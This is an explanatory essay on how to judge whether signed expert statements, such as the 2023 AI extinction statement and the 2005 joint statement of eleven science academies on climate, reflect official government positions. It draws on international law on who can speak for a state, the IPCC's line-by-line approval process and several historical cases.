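# Whether signed expert statements reflect the official positions of governments

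## What signed expert statements are and when a government has a position

A signed expert statement is a public text that named experts or scientific bodies endorse, such as an open letter, a petition or the closing statement of a conference. Scientists have issued such statements on nuclear weapons since the 1950s, and later on climate change and artificial intelligence. A government's official position is what it has itself declared or done, on a given date, through people or bodies entitled to speak for it. A statement signed by scientists usually does not meet that definition. The signers often come from several countries, and many work for universities, institutes or academies that a state funds or runs, so readers tend to treat their names as clues to what governments think, and sometimes they are good clues.

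### Two texts on AI risk from 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023), more than 370 people had signed by the following day. The three researchers in the headline were Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Center's list also includes a fourth signer from a Chinese institution, Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute.

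The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes these people as "AI professors from Chinese universities", a slightly different phrase that is closer to what the list can support. The list gives each signer's name and job title, and the Center confirmed by email or personal contact that each person had signed. This check rules out forged names, but it does not involve the signer's employer or government.

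Five months later, governments adopted their own text. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) came out of a two-day meeting at Bletchley Park in England. It lists 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union. New Zealand joined in October 2024. These governments recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI systems, through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control". The second phrase refers to what specialists call loss of control, the risk that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot stop or correct them. Expert statements tend to be blunter about this risk. In one quoted by Futurism, scientists meeting in Venice warned that loss of human control could be catastrophic "for all of humanity".

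Neither of the 2023 texts put anyone under a legal duty. O'Keeffe (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration*, a lawyer's note written the same month as the governments' November text, called that text a voluntary, non-binding commitment. The scientists' May statement does not specify who should act. A reader can attribute the belief in the May statement to Yi Zeng, who signed it, but not to China, just as Yoshua Bengio's signature does not make it Canada's position. A reader can, however, attribute the position in the November text to the Chinese government and to the American government of the day.

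The published text of the Declaration has no signatures, only a list of the countries represented, although it is usually described as signed. For example, *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, describes it as "signed by 28 countries". The evidence that the countries assented is in the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which records that the countries attending "agreed to" the Declaration. This is the host government's account of what other governments did. The China Daily article is some confirmation that China assented, but a statement from the Chinese foreign ministry would be better evidence than either source.

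A day later, the same summit produced another text, on testing AI models for safety. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, along with a group of AI companies. China isn't listed, so the claim that it signed up at Bletchley is true only of the earlier text. Its absence doesn't prove that Beijing objected to the second text, but nobody can cite that text as China's position.

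### Kinds of document

Several kinds of text fall between a letter by individuals and a declaration by governments. One is a statement from a Track 2 dialogue, which is a meeting between private experts from different countries on a matter their governments deal with. The name distinguishes it from Track 1, which is diplomacy between officials. Retired ambassadors and serving advisers may attend, and ministries may follow the talks closely, but no participant negotiates for a state.

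| Kind of document | Who endorses it | Whose view a reader can attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter or petition | Individuals, one by one | Each signer's own |
| Closing statement of a Track 2 dialogue | The experts who took part and signed | The signers' shared view |
| Joint statement of national academies | The academies, usually through their presidents | The academies' view as institutions, which individual members may not share |
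| Expert report approved by governments, such as the climate panel's summaries for policymakers | Experts write it, and government delegates approve some or all of the wording | The experts' assessment, which the approving governments have accepted |
| Declaration by governments | Governments, through ministers or other delegates | The governments' position on that date |

Titles are a poor guide to which row a document belongs in. In June 2026, a group of scientists at a Track 2 meeting in London signed the IDAIS London Declaration, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). IDAIS, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, is a series of such meetings. The London Declaration has a similar title to the Bletchley Declaration and covers much of the same subject matter, but its signatories were private experts, whereas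 governments agreed to the Bletchley Declaration.

The International AI Safety Report is harder to classify because governments helped set it up but independent experts decided what it said. The nations at Bletchley mandated it, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) records that 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, a list of the panel's members, says their job is to advise the report's chair on content, which is less than approving it. According to Bengio and colleagues, the independent experts had "full discretion" over what went in. A strong claim about loss of control in the report is therefore the view of its writers, which the nominating governments may or may not share.

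### Who can speak for a state

International lawyers have had to settle a strict version of this question. States sometimes make promises on their own, outside any treaty, and other states need to know which ones they can rely on. The International Law Commission (2006), whose jurists the UN General Assembly elects to develop and codify international law, adopted ten Guiding Principles on these unilateral declarations.

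Under Principle 4, a declaration binds a state only if it comes from "an authority vested with the power to do so". The head of state, the head of government and the minister for foreign affairs have that power by virtue of their functions. Other people can bind the state only in specified areas, if the state has authorised them and the subject falls within their competence. The Commission's commentary cites a 2006 remark by the International Court of Justice that this group may include ministers with technical portfolios and "even certain officials". An environment minister or a chief negotiator could therefore qualify. A professor could too, in principle, but only if there were evidence that the state had authorised them.

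The speaker's office alone does not make a declaration binding. Under Principle 1, the declaration must be public and show a will to be bound. Under Principle 7, its terms must be "clear and specific", and any doubt about their scope must be resolved narrowly. Under Principle 3, one should also consider its content, the circumstances and the reactions of others.

One of the Commission's examples shows how much depends on office. In 1952 the Colombian foreign minister sent Venezuela a note about sovereignty over the Los Monjes archipelago. Colombian law later treated the note as void because the minister had no authority to make such a commitment, but Colombia did not contest its validity internationally. It seems that the minister's office was what mattered to other states, even though the minister had exceeded the authority granted by Colombian law. Expertise has no comparable effect, so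 even the most respected oceanographer in Colombia could not have sent that note on the country's behalf.

The leading case on this question is the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974). In May 1973, Australia asked the Court to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. France answered that the Court had no jurisdiction, filed no pleadings and stayed away from the hearings. The judges therefore had to work out France's position from French officials' public statements, much as a reader of expert statements has to do.

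There was a fair amount of material:

- On 8 June 1974 the French president's office announced that France would be able to move to underground explosions once that summer's tests were over.
- Two days later the French embassy in Wellington told New Zealand that the coming atmospheric tests would "in the normal course of events" be the last.
- On 25 July the president told a press conference that he had made it clear that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last.
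- On 16 August the defence minister said on television that the government had done its best to make it so.
- On 25 September the foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that France had taken steps to go underground the following year.
- On 11 October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975, and when a questioner pointed out that he had left out "in the normal course of events", he agreed that he had.

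Australia's attorney-general told the Australian Senate in September that the French foreign minister's words fell "far short" of an undertaking. The International Court of Justice nevertheless found, by nine votes to six, that France had taken on an obligation to hold no more atmospheric tests in the region, that Australia had therefore got what it wanted, and that there was nothing left to decide. The Court reasoned that the president's public statements as head of state, spoken or written, are "in international relations acts of the French State", and that his statements and those of ministers acting under his authority formed a whole. It gave particular weight to the president's press conference and the defence minister's answer in October, because together they removed the earlier qualification.

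Canberra and the Court disagreed about what France had promised. The attorney-general complained that the assurances were not firm enough, but he didn't suggest that a French president or foreign minister lacked the standing to give them. If three hundred French physicists had signed a letter that July predicting the end of atmospheric testing, their prediction would have been correct, and perhaps well informed. But the letter would not have been an act of the French state, and Australia could not have held France to it.

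The same principles apply to the few signers of the 2023 extinction statement who held public office. Ted Lieu signed as a member of the US House of Representatives, and Audrey Tang signed while serving as Taiwan's minister of digital affairs. A single member of Congress cannot commit the United States, since Congress acts by vote. Tang's case is less clear, because AI plausibly falls within a digital minister's portfolio and the Court's 2006 remark leaves open the possibility that technical ministers can commit their governments. But the Center listed Tang under "Other Notable Figures", next to professors and company executives, and the statement contains no promise, only a claim about what ought to be a global priority. Tang's signature is decent evidence of what one minister believed, but it falls well short of a government's commitment.

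### Positions without legal force

France's statements in 1974 are unusual because they turned out to be legally binding. Governments usually state their policy without meaning to create legal obligations, and the International Court of Justice held that statements limiting a state's freedom should be interpreted restrictively. Joint texts work similarly. *Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements*, an article in the American Journal of International Law, describes the general view among lawyers that an agreement between states is not legally binding unless the parties intend it to be. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the Cold War blocs set out principles for relations in Europe, is the classic example of a solemn text that its signers did not intend as a treaty.

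*Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) sets out five draft conclusions that Fife presented in June 2026 as chair of the International Law Commission's drafting committee. Under these drafts, whether a text is binding depends on the participants' intention. An express clause that a text is not binding is "normally sufficient" to show this intention, though other provisions can contradict it. Without such a clause, the available elements are weighed together, case by case. A document titled "memorandum of understanding" can still be a treaty, as the judges found in a maritime dispute between Somalia and Kenya. The committee also avoided the phrase "other entities" in its definition, because people might have read it as covering private bodies, which are outside the topic. A statement by scientists is therefore not even a non-binding international agreement, whatever its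 title.

The Bletchley Declaration has no clause on whether it is legally binding. Its verbs are "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", its promises of cooperation are qualified by "as appropriate", and its participants reserved the right to take different approaches under their own laws, so O'Keeffe's reading of it as non-binding seems right. It is still an official position, as is the US-led political declaration on military uses of AI, which the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* also describes as not legally binding. A text can state a government's position without binding the government, and readers of expert statements nearly always need to know only whether it states the position.

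The everyday evidence for a position is fairly mundane:

- laws, decrees and regulations
- votes, in a parliament or in an international body
- speeches and interviews by leaders and responsible ministers
- documents that ministries and agencies publish, including diplomatic notes, strategies and technical guidance.

The French record of 1974 includes most of these and shows the risk of relying on any one. The announcement of 8 June accompanied a decree that put the security measures in the Pacific test zone back into force. The prime minister had told the National Assembly that nuclear testing would continue. Someone with only those two items would have concluded that France meant to carry on as before. The president's statement in July clarified that testing would continue, but underground.

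These items also differ in how strongly they show a government's position. A law in force is usually better evidence than a speech, because changing it takes effort. An agency's document may represent only the agency, and a draft may represent only the people who wrote it. A document like the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of 2025, which Xu describes as guidance on classifying and countering risks, is a better starting point for finding China's official view of AI risk than the signatures of four professors.

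A text that a government adopted in November 2023 is evidence of its position at that time, but a later government may have kept that position, dropped it or forgotten about it. The British government's website now marks the Bletchley chair's summary as a publication of the "2022 to 2024 Sunak Conservative government", and it is sensible for readers to date other texts in the same way.

### Four meanings of "reflects"

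People usually say that a signed statement "reflects" a government's official position, but they use the word for quite different relationships. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a recent example of the ambiguity. MIRI is an American non-profit that warns about advanced AI. The paper includes Yi Zeng's signing of the extinction statement among its signs of hope from China, but his signature could be a sign of at least four different things.

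- **Authorisation**: the government asked or empowered the signers to speak for it. The delegates who agreed to the Bletchley Declaration were acting for their governments.
- **Permission**: the government could have prevented the signature and did not. A ministry learns that a scientist at one of its laboratories plans to sign a letter, has the power to forbid it, and lets it go ahead.
- **Agreement**: the statement and the official position have the same content, whatever the reason. Zeng put his name to a warning about extreme AI risk in May 2023, and in November China joined other governments in recognising a potential for catastrophic harm.
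- **Influence**: the statement changed the official position, or the official position shaped the statement. The governments at Bletchley mandated an expert report, and without that decision the experts would not have written it.

Agreement between a signed statement and a government's position is the easiest sign of authorisation to observe and the easiest to read too much into. The statement Zeng signed partly matches China's later position, though "extinction" is not in the Bletchley text. But it would match just as well if Chinese officials had asked him to sign, had known and not cared, or had never heard of the Center for AI Safety. Showing authorisation requires other evidence, such as an instruction, a mandate, or an official's confirmation that the signer was speaking for the government.

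A government can be said to have permitted a signature only if it could have stopped it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, signed the same statement as Zeng. The US government had no lawful way to forbid this, so nothing about its position can be inferred from its silence. When a government could have stopped a signature but didn't, that shows at most that it tolerated the signature. Officials may agree with the signer, but they may also not have noticed, think the matter too small to bother with, or find it convenient for a private person to air a view they can later disown.

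In the preamble to its 2006 principles, the International Law Commission noted that silence can bind a state when other states "may reasonably rely" on it. A foreign ministry seems unlikely to rely on a government's failure to comment on a professor's letter, so the principle gives little support for inferring a government's position from its silence about such a letter.

Whether a statement influenced governments is a separate question, about cause. In 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Chinese and Western scientists met at Ditchley Park near Oxford and issued a joint statement on AI safety. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* says one of their aims was to "inform intergovernmental processes". Governments then adopted a text with overlapping concerns. This suggests influence but does not establish it, because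 the texts could also overlap if diplomats had settled most of the wording before the scientists met, or if both groups had been reading the same research. Drafts that changed after the statement appeared, or officials' accounts of what changed their minds, would be much better evidence.

A government can influence an expert statement without agreeing with it. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report and had a say in who advised on it, which is about as much influence as they can have over an expert text without editing it. But they left the contents to the experts, and any government can still reject its findings.

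## Establish in what capacity the experts signed and who approved the text

A name under a statement may mean only that one person agrees with it, or it may mean that an academy or even a ministry cleared every line. Readers can usually find out which by making five checks, starting with the quickest:

1. Read the name line and any disclaimer. An employer's name after a signature often serves only to identify the person, and the phrase that makes this clear may sit in a footnote that news reports leave out.
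2. Find out who convened the signers and who paid. The press contact, the secretariat and the copyright line are good places to look.
3. Find out who drafted the text. Many signers of a joint statement first see it when it is nearly finished, so the drafters' views may explain the wording better than the signers' views do.
4. Find out who had to approve the wording, and whether any of them could have blocked it.
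5. Find out whether governments chose the signers and, if so, whether they also told them what to say.

Approval matters most, because a text becomes a government's official position only if someone entitled to speak for that government has agreed to it.

Even the title an expert gives can be misleading. In July 2004 INQUA (2004), an international union of scientists who study the most recent geological period, complained to the president of the Russian Academy of Sciences about Nils-Axel Mörner, a speaker at the Academy's climate seminar. Mörner had attacked the science of climate change while claiming to be president of the union's commission on sea level change.

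### Individuals who share an institution

In May 2010 the journal Science published a letter from 255 members of the US National Academy of Sciences, 11 of them Nobel laureates. They wrote that humans are changing the climate in threatening ways and condemned political attacks on climate scientists. The Academy is a private body chartered by Congress to advise the US government, so a reader could easily take the letter for the Academy's view, or for something close to the government's.

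The headline of the Pacific Institute's press release, *255 members of the National Academy of Sciences defend climate science integrity* (2010), encourages readers to think the statement came from the Academy. Only the last paragraph says that the members were "signing on as individuals". The lead signer was Peter Gleick, who ran the Pacific Institute, a research organisation in California. Skeptical Science, a website that answers doubts about climate science, quotes his explanation that the organisers wanted a statement quickly, so they asked only a small fraction of the Academy's members, mostly in the sections that knew the subject best. He also said that the signers were not speaking for the Academy.

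The number 255 is not the result of a ballot, and we can't conclude anything from the other members' absence. When Gleick republished the letter almost two years later in *Climate Change and the Integrity of Science. Redux*, he introduced it as "signed by 255 members of the U.S. National Academy of Sciences". This is accurate, but a hurried reader could still misunderstand it.

### The eleven academies of 2005

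The Academy had already stated its view as an institution by then. On 7 June 2005, eleven national academies published a joint statement called "Global response to climate change". They were the academies of Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A month later, the leaders of the G8, a group of large industrial countries, met at Gleneagles in Scotland.

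Farber (2005) forwarded the full text to a mailing list the same day, in *World scientists statement on global warming*. The academies wrote that human activities had likely caused most of the recent warming, and that the science was "sufficiently clear to justify nations taking prompt action". Among other things, they asked world leaders to acknowledge the threat, identify cost-effective steps towards a long-term reduction in emissions, and launch an international study of targets for greenhouse gas concentrations. They did not mention the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limits the emissions of industrialised countries.

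The academies signed the statement as institutions, through their presidents. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *CAS joins science academies across the world* (2005) records that the Academy's president, Lu Yongxiang, signed with his ten counterparts. The Science Council of Japan's *President's Comments* (2005) reports that the Council handed the statement to Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi. The Council's president, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, described the text as a summary of the views of scientists in various countries. Handing the statement to Koizumi is mild evidence that he had not already approved it, since there would have been little point in delivering it if he had.

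The American academy had stayed out of a similar statement four years earlier. According to the Royal Society's *The Science of Climate Change* (2001), the Society, Britain's academy, initiated that statement, and the signers called ratification of the Kyoto Protocol a small but essential first step. The blogger borislvin (2005), in *Российские академики не изменили свою позицию по Киотскому протоколу*, reposted a BBC report from the time in which Robert May, the Society's president, said that every academy he had approached agreed to sign except the American one. The Bush administration had asked the US academy to review the science, and the academy felt it couldn't pre-empt its own review. Cicerone, who chaired the review, confirmed to a Senate committee in *Current State of Climate Science* (2005) that the White House had requested it. The Academy's work for the government thus kept it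 from signing in 2001, and the missing signature did not show that it doubted the science.

By 2005 the Academy had long since delivered the review, and the new statement left Kyoto out. This probably made it easier for the Americans to sign, and perhaps for the Russians too.

Bruce Alberts, the president of the US academy, later wrote that the eleven academies had planned to publish the statement in May, but that preparing it and "securing its approval" took longer than they had expected. They published it a few days after all of them had approved it. Alberts described approvals by the academies themselves and did not mention any government having a say.

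The press release caused the trouble. In the Royal Society's *Clear science demands prompt action on climate change say G8 science academies* (2005), May called US climate policy "misguided" and said that the Bush administration had consistently refused to accept the advice of the US academy. He also criticized his own government, saying that most of Britain's cuts in carbon dioxide had been "almost accidental". None of this is in the joint statement. The US National Academies' announcement of the same day, *Science Academies Issue Statements On Climate Change, African Development* (2005), contains no criticism of anybody's policy and presents the statement as an echo of the Academy's earlier reports.

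The next day Larry Craig, a Republican senator from Idaho, wrote to Alberts asking for clarification. Alberts replied on 9 June in a letter on the letterhead of the president of the National Academy of Sciences (2005). He was "very dismayed" by the press release. Nobody had shown it to the US academy before publication, it did not represent the Academy's views, and it misdescribed both the joint statement and a 1992 Academy report. He had already written to May to complain. But he stood by the joint statement, which he said the academies had "carefully prepared" and which he considered consistent with the Academy's reports of 1992 and 2001.

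Alberts did not specify what was wrong with May's use of the 1992 report. May had quoted its statement that the threat was "sufficient to justify action now" and added, in his own words, "by reducing emissions of greenhouse gases". That addition may have been part of the problem.

People who wanted to use the episode tended not to distinguish the statement from the press release. In *Down-to-Earth Solutions*, on his website, Craig said the reply highlighted the Royal Society's misrepresentation of the US academy. He linked to the letter but did not mention that Alberts had defended the statement in it. *National Academies' Statement on Global Warming Unravels*, a commentary from the Reason Foundation, an American libertarian think tank, quotes an email in which Alberts objected to the press release, but its headline is about the statement. Senator Jeff Bingaman, a Democrat, took the opposite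 position. According to the Senate Energy Committee's *National Academies of Science and Global Climate Change*, he said that the energy bill then before the Senate, with its amendments, would do most of what the academies recommended.

*The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Tony Blair* (2005), a transcript in the Public Papers of the Presidents, is a much better source than any of these for the official position of the United States on that date. At the news conference, held at the White House on the afternoon of 7 June, a British reporter asked George W. Bush whether he believed that climate change was man-made and whether he had a responsibility to reverse it. Bush called climate change "a serious, long-term issue that needs to be dealt with" and listed his government's spending on research, hydrogen cars and clean coal. He said "We want to know more about it," but did not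 say whether it was man-made. The environmental news service edie reported that he offered no hope of backing the Kyoto Protocol, which his administration had abandoned in 2001.

Bush and the academies agreed on some things, such as sharing clean technology with developing countries, but they disagreed on the main point of the academies' statement, that governments already knew enough to start cutting emissions promptly. The US academy and the US president took these different positions on the same day. The National Academy of Sciences' signature committed only the Academy, and the administration continued its own policy.

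### The Russian Academy and the Kyoto Protocol

The Russian government had asked the Russian Academy of Sciences for advice on ratifying the Kyoto Protocol, and the Academy's experts had given it. *The Activities of the Russian Academy of Science's Council* (Sobisevich, 2020) describes how President Vladimir Putin told his adviser Andrei Illarionov to find out whether ratification was in Russia's national interest. Illarionov did not fully trust the UN's climate panel, so he turned to Yuri Osipov, the Academy's president, and Yuri Izrael, a well-known climatologist.

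The Academy set up a seminar, which first met in January 2004 with Izrael as chair. Illarionov argued at that meeting that the Protocol could hurt the Russian economy and discriminated between countries. He was the official who had requested the advice, and the check on conveners is meant to identify cases like this, where the person requesting advice has a strong opinion about what it should be.

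In a written report to Putin on 17 May 2004, Osipov said the scientists believed that the Protocol had no scientific basis and would not achieve the aim of the UN climate convention, and that ratifying it would make it impossible for Russia to double its GDP.

It is doubtful that this was the Academy's settled view. *Kyoto's Future Lies in Putin's Hands*, a Moscow Times comment article by Alexander Golub and Benito Müller, who favoured ratification, says that the document was titled "Preliminary Findings" and that Osipov told Putin the Academy had not reached its final position. That July a group of Russian academics, including nine of the Academy's economists, publicly disagreed with the findings. The energy and economy ministries were also known to favour ratification.

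The government then did the opposite of what the seminar had advised. At a summit with the European Union in May 2004, Putin promised to speed up ratification after the EU backed Russia's bid to join the World Trade Organization. Physics Today's *Russia to Ratify Climate Protocol* (2004) reported that his cabinet recommended ratification in the autumn, and WIPO's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* gives 18 November 2004 as the date Russia ratified. The May 2004 advice came from the country's leading scientific body, at the request of the president's own adviser, but anyone who took it for Russia's official position would have been wrong within six months.

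In June 2005 Osipov signed the joint statement of the eleven academies. His climate experts learned its contents rather late. On 1 July, the state news agency RIA Novosti reported, Izrael told a press conference that the seminar had discussed the statement collectively for the first time that day. He called Osipov's signature a misunderstanding. The seminar had confirmed its opposition to the Kyoto Protocol and asked Osipov to withdraw his name. Izrael said that deciding on the best way out was a matter of honour for Osipov.

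The seminar only made a request, and the news report doesn't say that Osipov agreed to it, although the Reason Foundation reprinted a description of this as a "public retraction" by the Russian Academy. Osipov also hadn't strictly contradicted the seminar, since the academies had said nothing about Kyoto. Space Daily reported that Izrael later co-wrote a joint academies' statement on climate change, so perhaps part of his complaint in 2005 was that nobody had consulted him.

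By the time Osipov signed, Russia was a party to the Kyoto Protocol, and his signature was closer to official policy than his seminar's advice was. The evidence shows only that Osipov, the Academy's president, signed before its climate seminar had discussed the text, not that the Kremlin had cleared his signature. The line "Russian Academy of Sciences, Russia" at the foot of the statement has the same format as the ten lines around it, so a reader could not have learned any of this from the page.

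### Summaries that governments approve line by line

In 2005 the academies relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body whose judgement Illarionov distrusted. Its members are 195 governments, but scientists write its reports. Governments and observer organisations nominate the scientists, and the governments elect a bureau, which selects the authors from the nominees. So governments help choose the experts, but the authors don't take instructions from the countries that nominated them.

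Under the panel's rules, governments "accept" the long chapters of a report, which means they agree that the chapters give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view, without discussing each line. They "approve" the summary for policymakers, which means their delegates discuss and agree on every line.

An approval meeting takes about a week. The chair puts a sentence on the screen, and delegates propose changes. The authors explain what the chapters support. If the delegates can't agree, a smaller group drafts new wording and brings it back. The sentence passes when no government objects, though a government that still disagrees can ask the panel to record its view.

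The authors can refuse a change that would make the summary inconsistent with the chapters, but they can't force governments to keep a sentence. A government will therefore find it difficult to add a false claim to the summary but fairly easy to get a true one removed.

This happened on a large scale in Berlin in April 2014, when governments met to approve the summary of the panel's report on mitigation, or reducing emissions. The authors' draft included figures showing emissions by country income group. The 1992 climate convention puts heavier duties on a fixed list of industrialised countries, and negotiators were then preparing the talks that led to the Paris Agreement. Several emerging economies were in an income group whose emissions had grown very fast, and some governments feared that others would use the figures to argue for a new division of duties. The governments deleted the figures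 and the accompanying text.

Governments also cut most of the section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had led work on the underlying chapter, complained in an open letter that about three quarters of the text had gone because delegates would approve only wording that made no government uncomfortable. He suggested that "Summary by Policymakers" would be a more accurate title. Navroz Dubash and two colleagues, who had also helped write the report, were less critical. They argued in Science that how countries are grouped has political implications, so governments' interest in it was more than interference with the facts.

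Both the income figures and the longer account of cooperation remained in the full report, which the same governments accepted that week. The chapters are therefore the better source for what the experts thought, while the summary is better evidence about governments. Every delegation in the room, including those that wanted weaker wording, agreed to each sentence in the summary. Their governments have accepted those sentences as a fair account of the science but have not promised to act on them. If a sentence is missing, at least one government probably objected, but the summary doesn't show which one.

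### Two expert reports on AI

No government can edit the International AI Safety Report in this way. Bengio and colleagues state that its advisory panel of nominees "provided technical feedback only". The writers considered the comments and used them "where appropriate", so a sentence could stay in the report even if a nominee objected to it.

The 2026 edition names 29 countries as nominators, including China, India, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not the United States. The word "including" before the report's list means it might be incomplete, but this is unlikely because the 29 countries and three international organisations fit the report's count of "over 30". A US official sat on the panel for the first edition in January 2025, so the country's absence a year later seems to be a government decision, although the report gives no reason for it.

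Many Americans had other roles in the report. Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was in the writing group, and Stuart Russell, Alondra Nelson and Arvind Narayanan were among the senior advisers. American universities were heavily involved but the US government was not, so counting affiliations would give a misleading picture of the government's role. Similarly, Ya-Qin Zhang and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University are listed as senior advisers, a separate group from the panel that included China's nominee.

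The report's disclaimer says that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, any individual writer, or the chair, Yoshua Bengio, although he has "ultimate responsibility" for it. The report is the joint work of its writers, so one cannot assume that any one of them agrees with every sentence. A reader who checked only the conveners would mistake it for a British government publication, because it is Crown copyright, its contact address is at a British ministry, and nine of the fourteen people in its secretariat worked for the UK's AI Security Institute.

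The document contains two short official texts, the forewords by Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI and online safety, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister whose portfolio includes information technology. Vaishnaw wrote that global frameworks for managing AI risk are "still immature". One can quote this as the view of the responsible Indian minister, but one can't quote the document's chapter on loss of control that way.

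The United Nations' own scientific panel on AI is set up differently. Its 40 members serve in their personal capacity under the General Assembly resolution that created the panel in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposed the members, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

This vote is good evidence of official positions, but only on whether the panel should exist with those members. The states that voted in favour had not seen any of its findings. The American vote is an act of the US government, so it is better evidence of the government's attitude to the panel than the presence of American scientists on it is.

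The panel presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that its co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's role as a source of evidence. But Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors argued in Tech Policy Press in July that the report does not establish the panel's independence. Governments at Geneva received the report without approving its wording, and delegates stated their own positions in separate speeches. The American speaker, an adviser from the White House science office, talked mainly about adoption and economic growth.

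Bengio's name is on the 2023 extinction statement, the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report, but he did not speak for Canada in any of them. He signed the statement as an individual, chaired the safety report under a mandate from governments, and worked on the UN report as co-chair of a panel whose members serve in their personal capacity.

### The cases side by side

| Text | Who signed or wrote it | Who approved the wording | Whom it commits |
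|---|---|---|---|
| Letter in Science, 2010 | 255 members of the US National Academy of Sciences, as individuals | The signers | Each signer |
| Joint academies' statement, 2005 | Eleven national academies, through their presidents | The academies; the Russian Academy's climate seminar discussed it only afterwards | The academies as institutions |
| Press release on that statement, 2005 | The Royal Society | The Royal Society alone | The Royal Society |
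| Preliminary findings on the Kyoto Protocol, 2004 | A seminar of the Russian Academy of Sciences | The Academy's president sent them on as preliminary | The seminar, and the Academy at most provisionally |
| IPCC summary on mitigation, 2014 | Scientists whom the panel's bureau selected | Governments, line by line, with the authors checking it against the chapters | Governments, to the summary as a fair account of the science but to no policy |
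| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Independent experts under Bengio | The writers; government nominees only commented | The writing team jointly |
| First report of the UN scientific panel on AI, 2026 | 40 experts in their personal capacity | The panel; states voted only on its membership | The panel |

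## Weigh the signatures of government advisers and employees

Some signers are much closer to a government than a university professor is. They sit on its advisory councils or draw its salary, so a reader may reason that the statement shows the government's view. This is a better argument than one from nationality, but it needs several premises that people rarely spell out:

1. The signer knows what the government's position is.
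2. The signer is speaking as the holder of the post, not in a personal capacity.
3. The post obliges its holder to keep to the government's position in public.
4. The government would stop or punish a statement it disagreed with.
5. The signer held the post at the time of signing.

Anyone who relies on the inference should have some evidence for each of these.

### Eighteen physicists and the West German army

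On 12 April 1957 eighteen West German nuclear scientists, four of them Nobel laureates, publicly opposed plans to arm the Bundeswehr, the country's new army, with nuclear weapons. They wrote that a single tactical, or battlefield, weapon had an effect similar to the Hiroshima bomb's. They thought a small country like theirs would protect itself best by voluntarily giving up nuclear weapons of every kind. They added that none of them would be willing to work on producing, testing or using such weapons, according to the English translation in the University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto*.

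Several of the eighteen held positions in the German Atomic Commission, which advised the government. The commission had first met in January 1956 under Franz Josef Strauß, then the minister for atomic affairs. Otto Hahn was one of his three deputies, and Werner Heisenberg and Otto Haxel were members. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker belonged to its working group on nuclear physics. He had sought the appointment so that he would learn early of any military plans.

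They did not learn the government's position from these posts. In November 1956 members of the working group wrote to Strauß, by then defence minister, and to his successor at the atomic ministry. They explained that they had taken the government's renunciation of nuclear weapons to be final, and asked for a binding assurance that their fears were groundless. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had renounced only the production of such weapons on West German soil. He had spoken against converting the army to nuclear arms as late as August 1956, but changed his mind within months.

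Strauß met the physicists in January 1957, berated them and threatened them with the law on treason. He then told them that the government wanted a strong nuclear force for the European members of NATO, not a national one. On 5 April Adenauer told the press that tactical nuclear weapons were merely a further development of artillery and that the Bundeswehr had to have them. Weizsäcker drafted the declaration in response, and Hahn had it telephoned to a news agency and a newspaper.

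Adenauer answered on the same day, pointing out that he was the one responsible for policy. He said the government agreed with the scientists if they wanted controlled worldwide disarmament. But their advice that a small country should give up nuclear weapons, he said, had nothing to do with scientific knowledge and was purely a matter of foreign and military policy. Three days later, Strauß complained that the scientists had published their appeal without first contacting the government. Such direct evidence that a government did not authorise a statement is unusual.

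Contemporary readers don't seem to have mistaken the declaration for government policy. The Spectator, a British weekly, reported within days in *Adenauer and the Gottingen Veto* (1957) that the scientists had "denounced their government's plans". Later descriptions are less careful. The University of Göttingen attributes the declaration's release to a "Nuclear Physics" commission of the German Physical Society, although the text ends with eighteen names and no institution. Posts on a commission also did not give the scientists a share in decisions, and Lorenz, in a dissertation on the declaration, calls the eighteen "a blocked elite".

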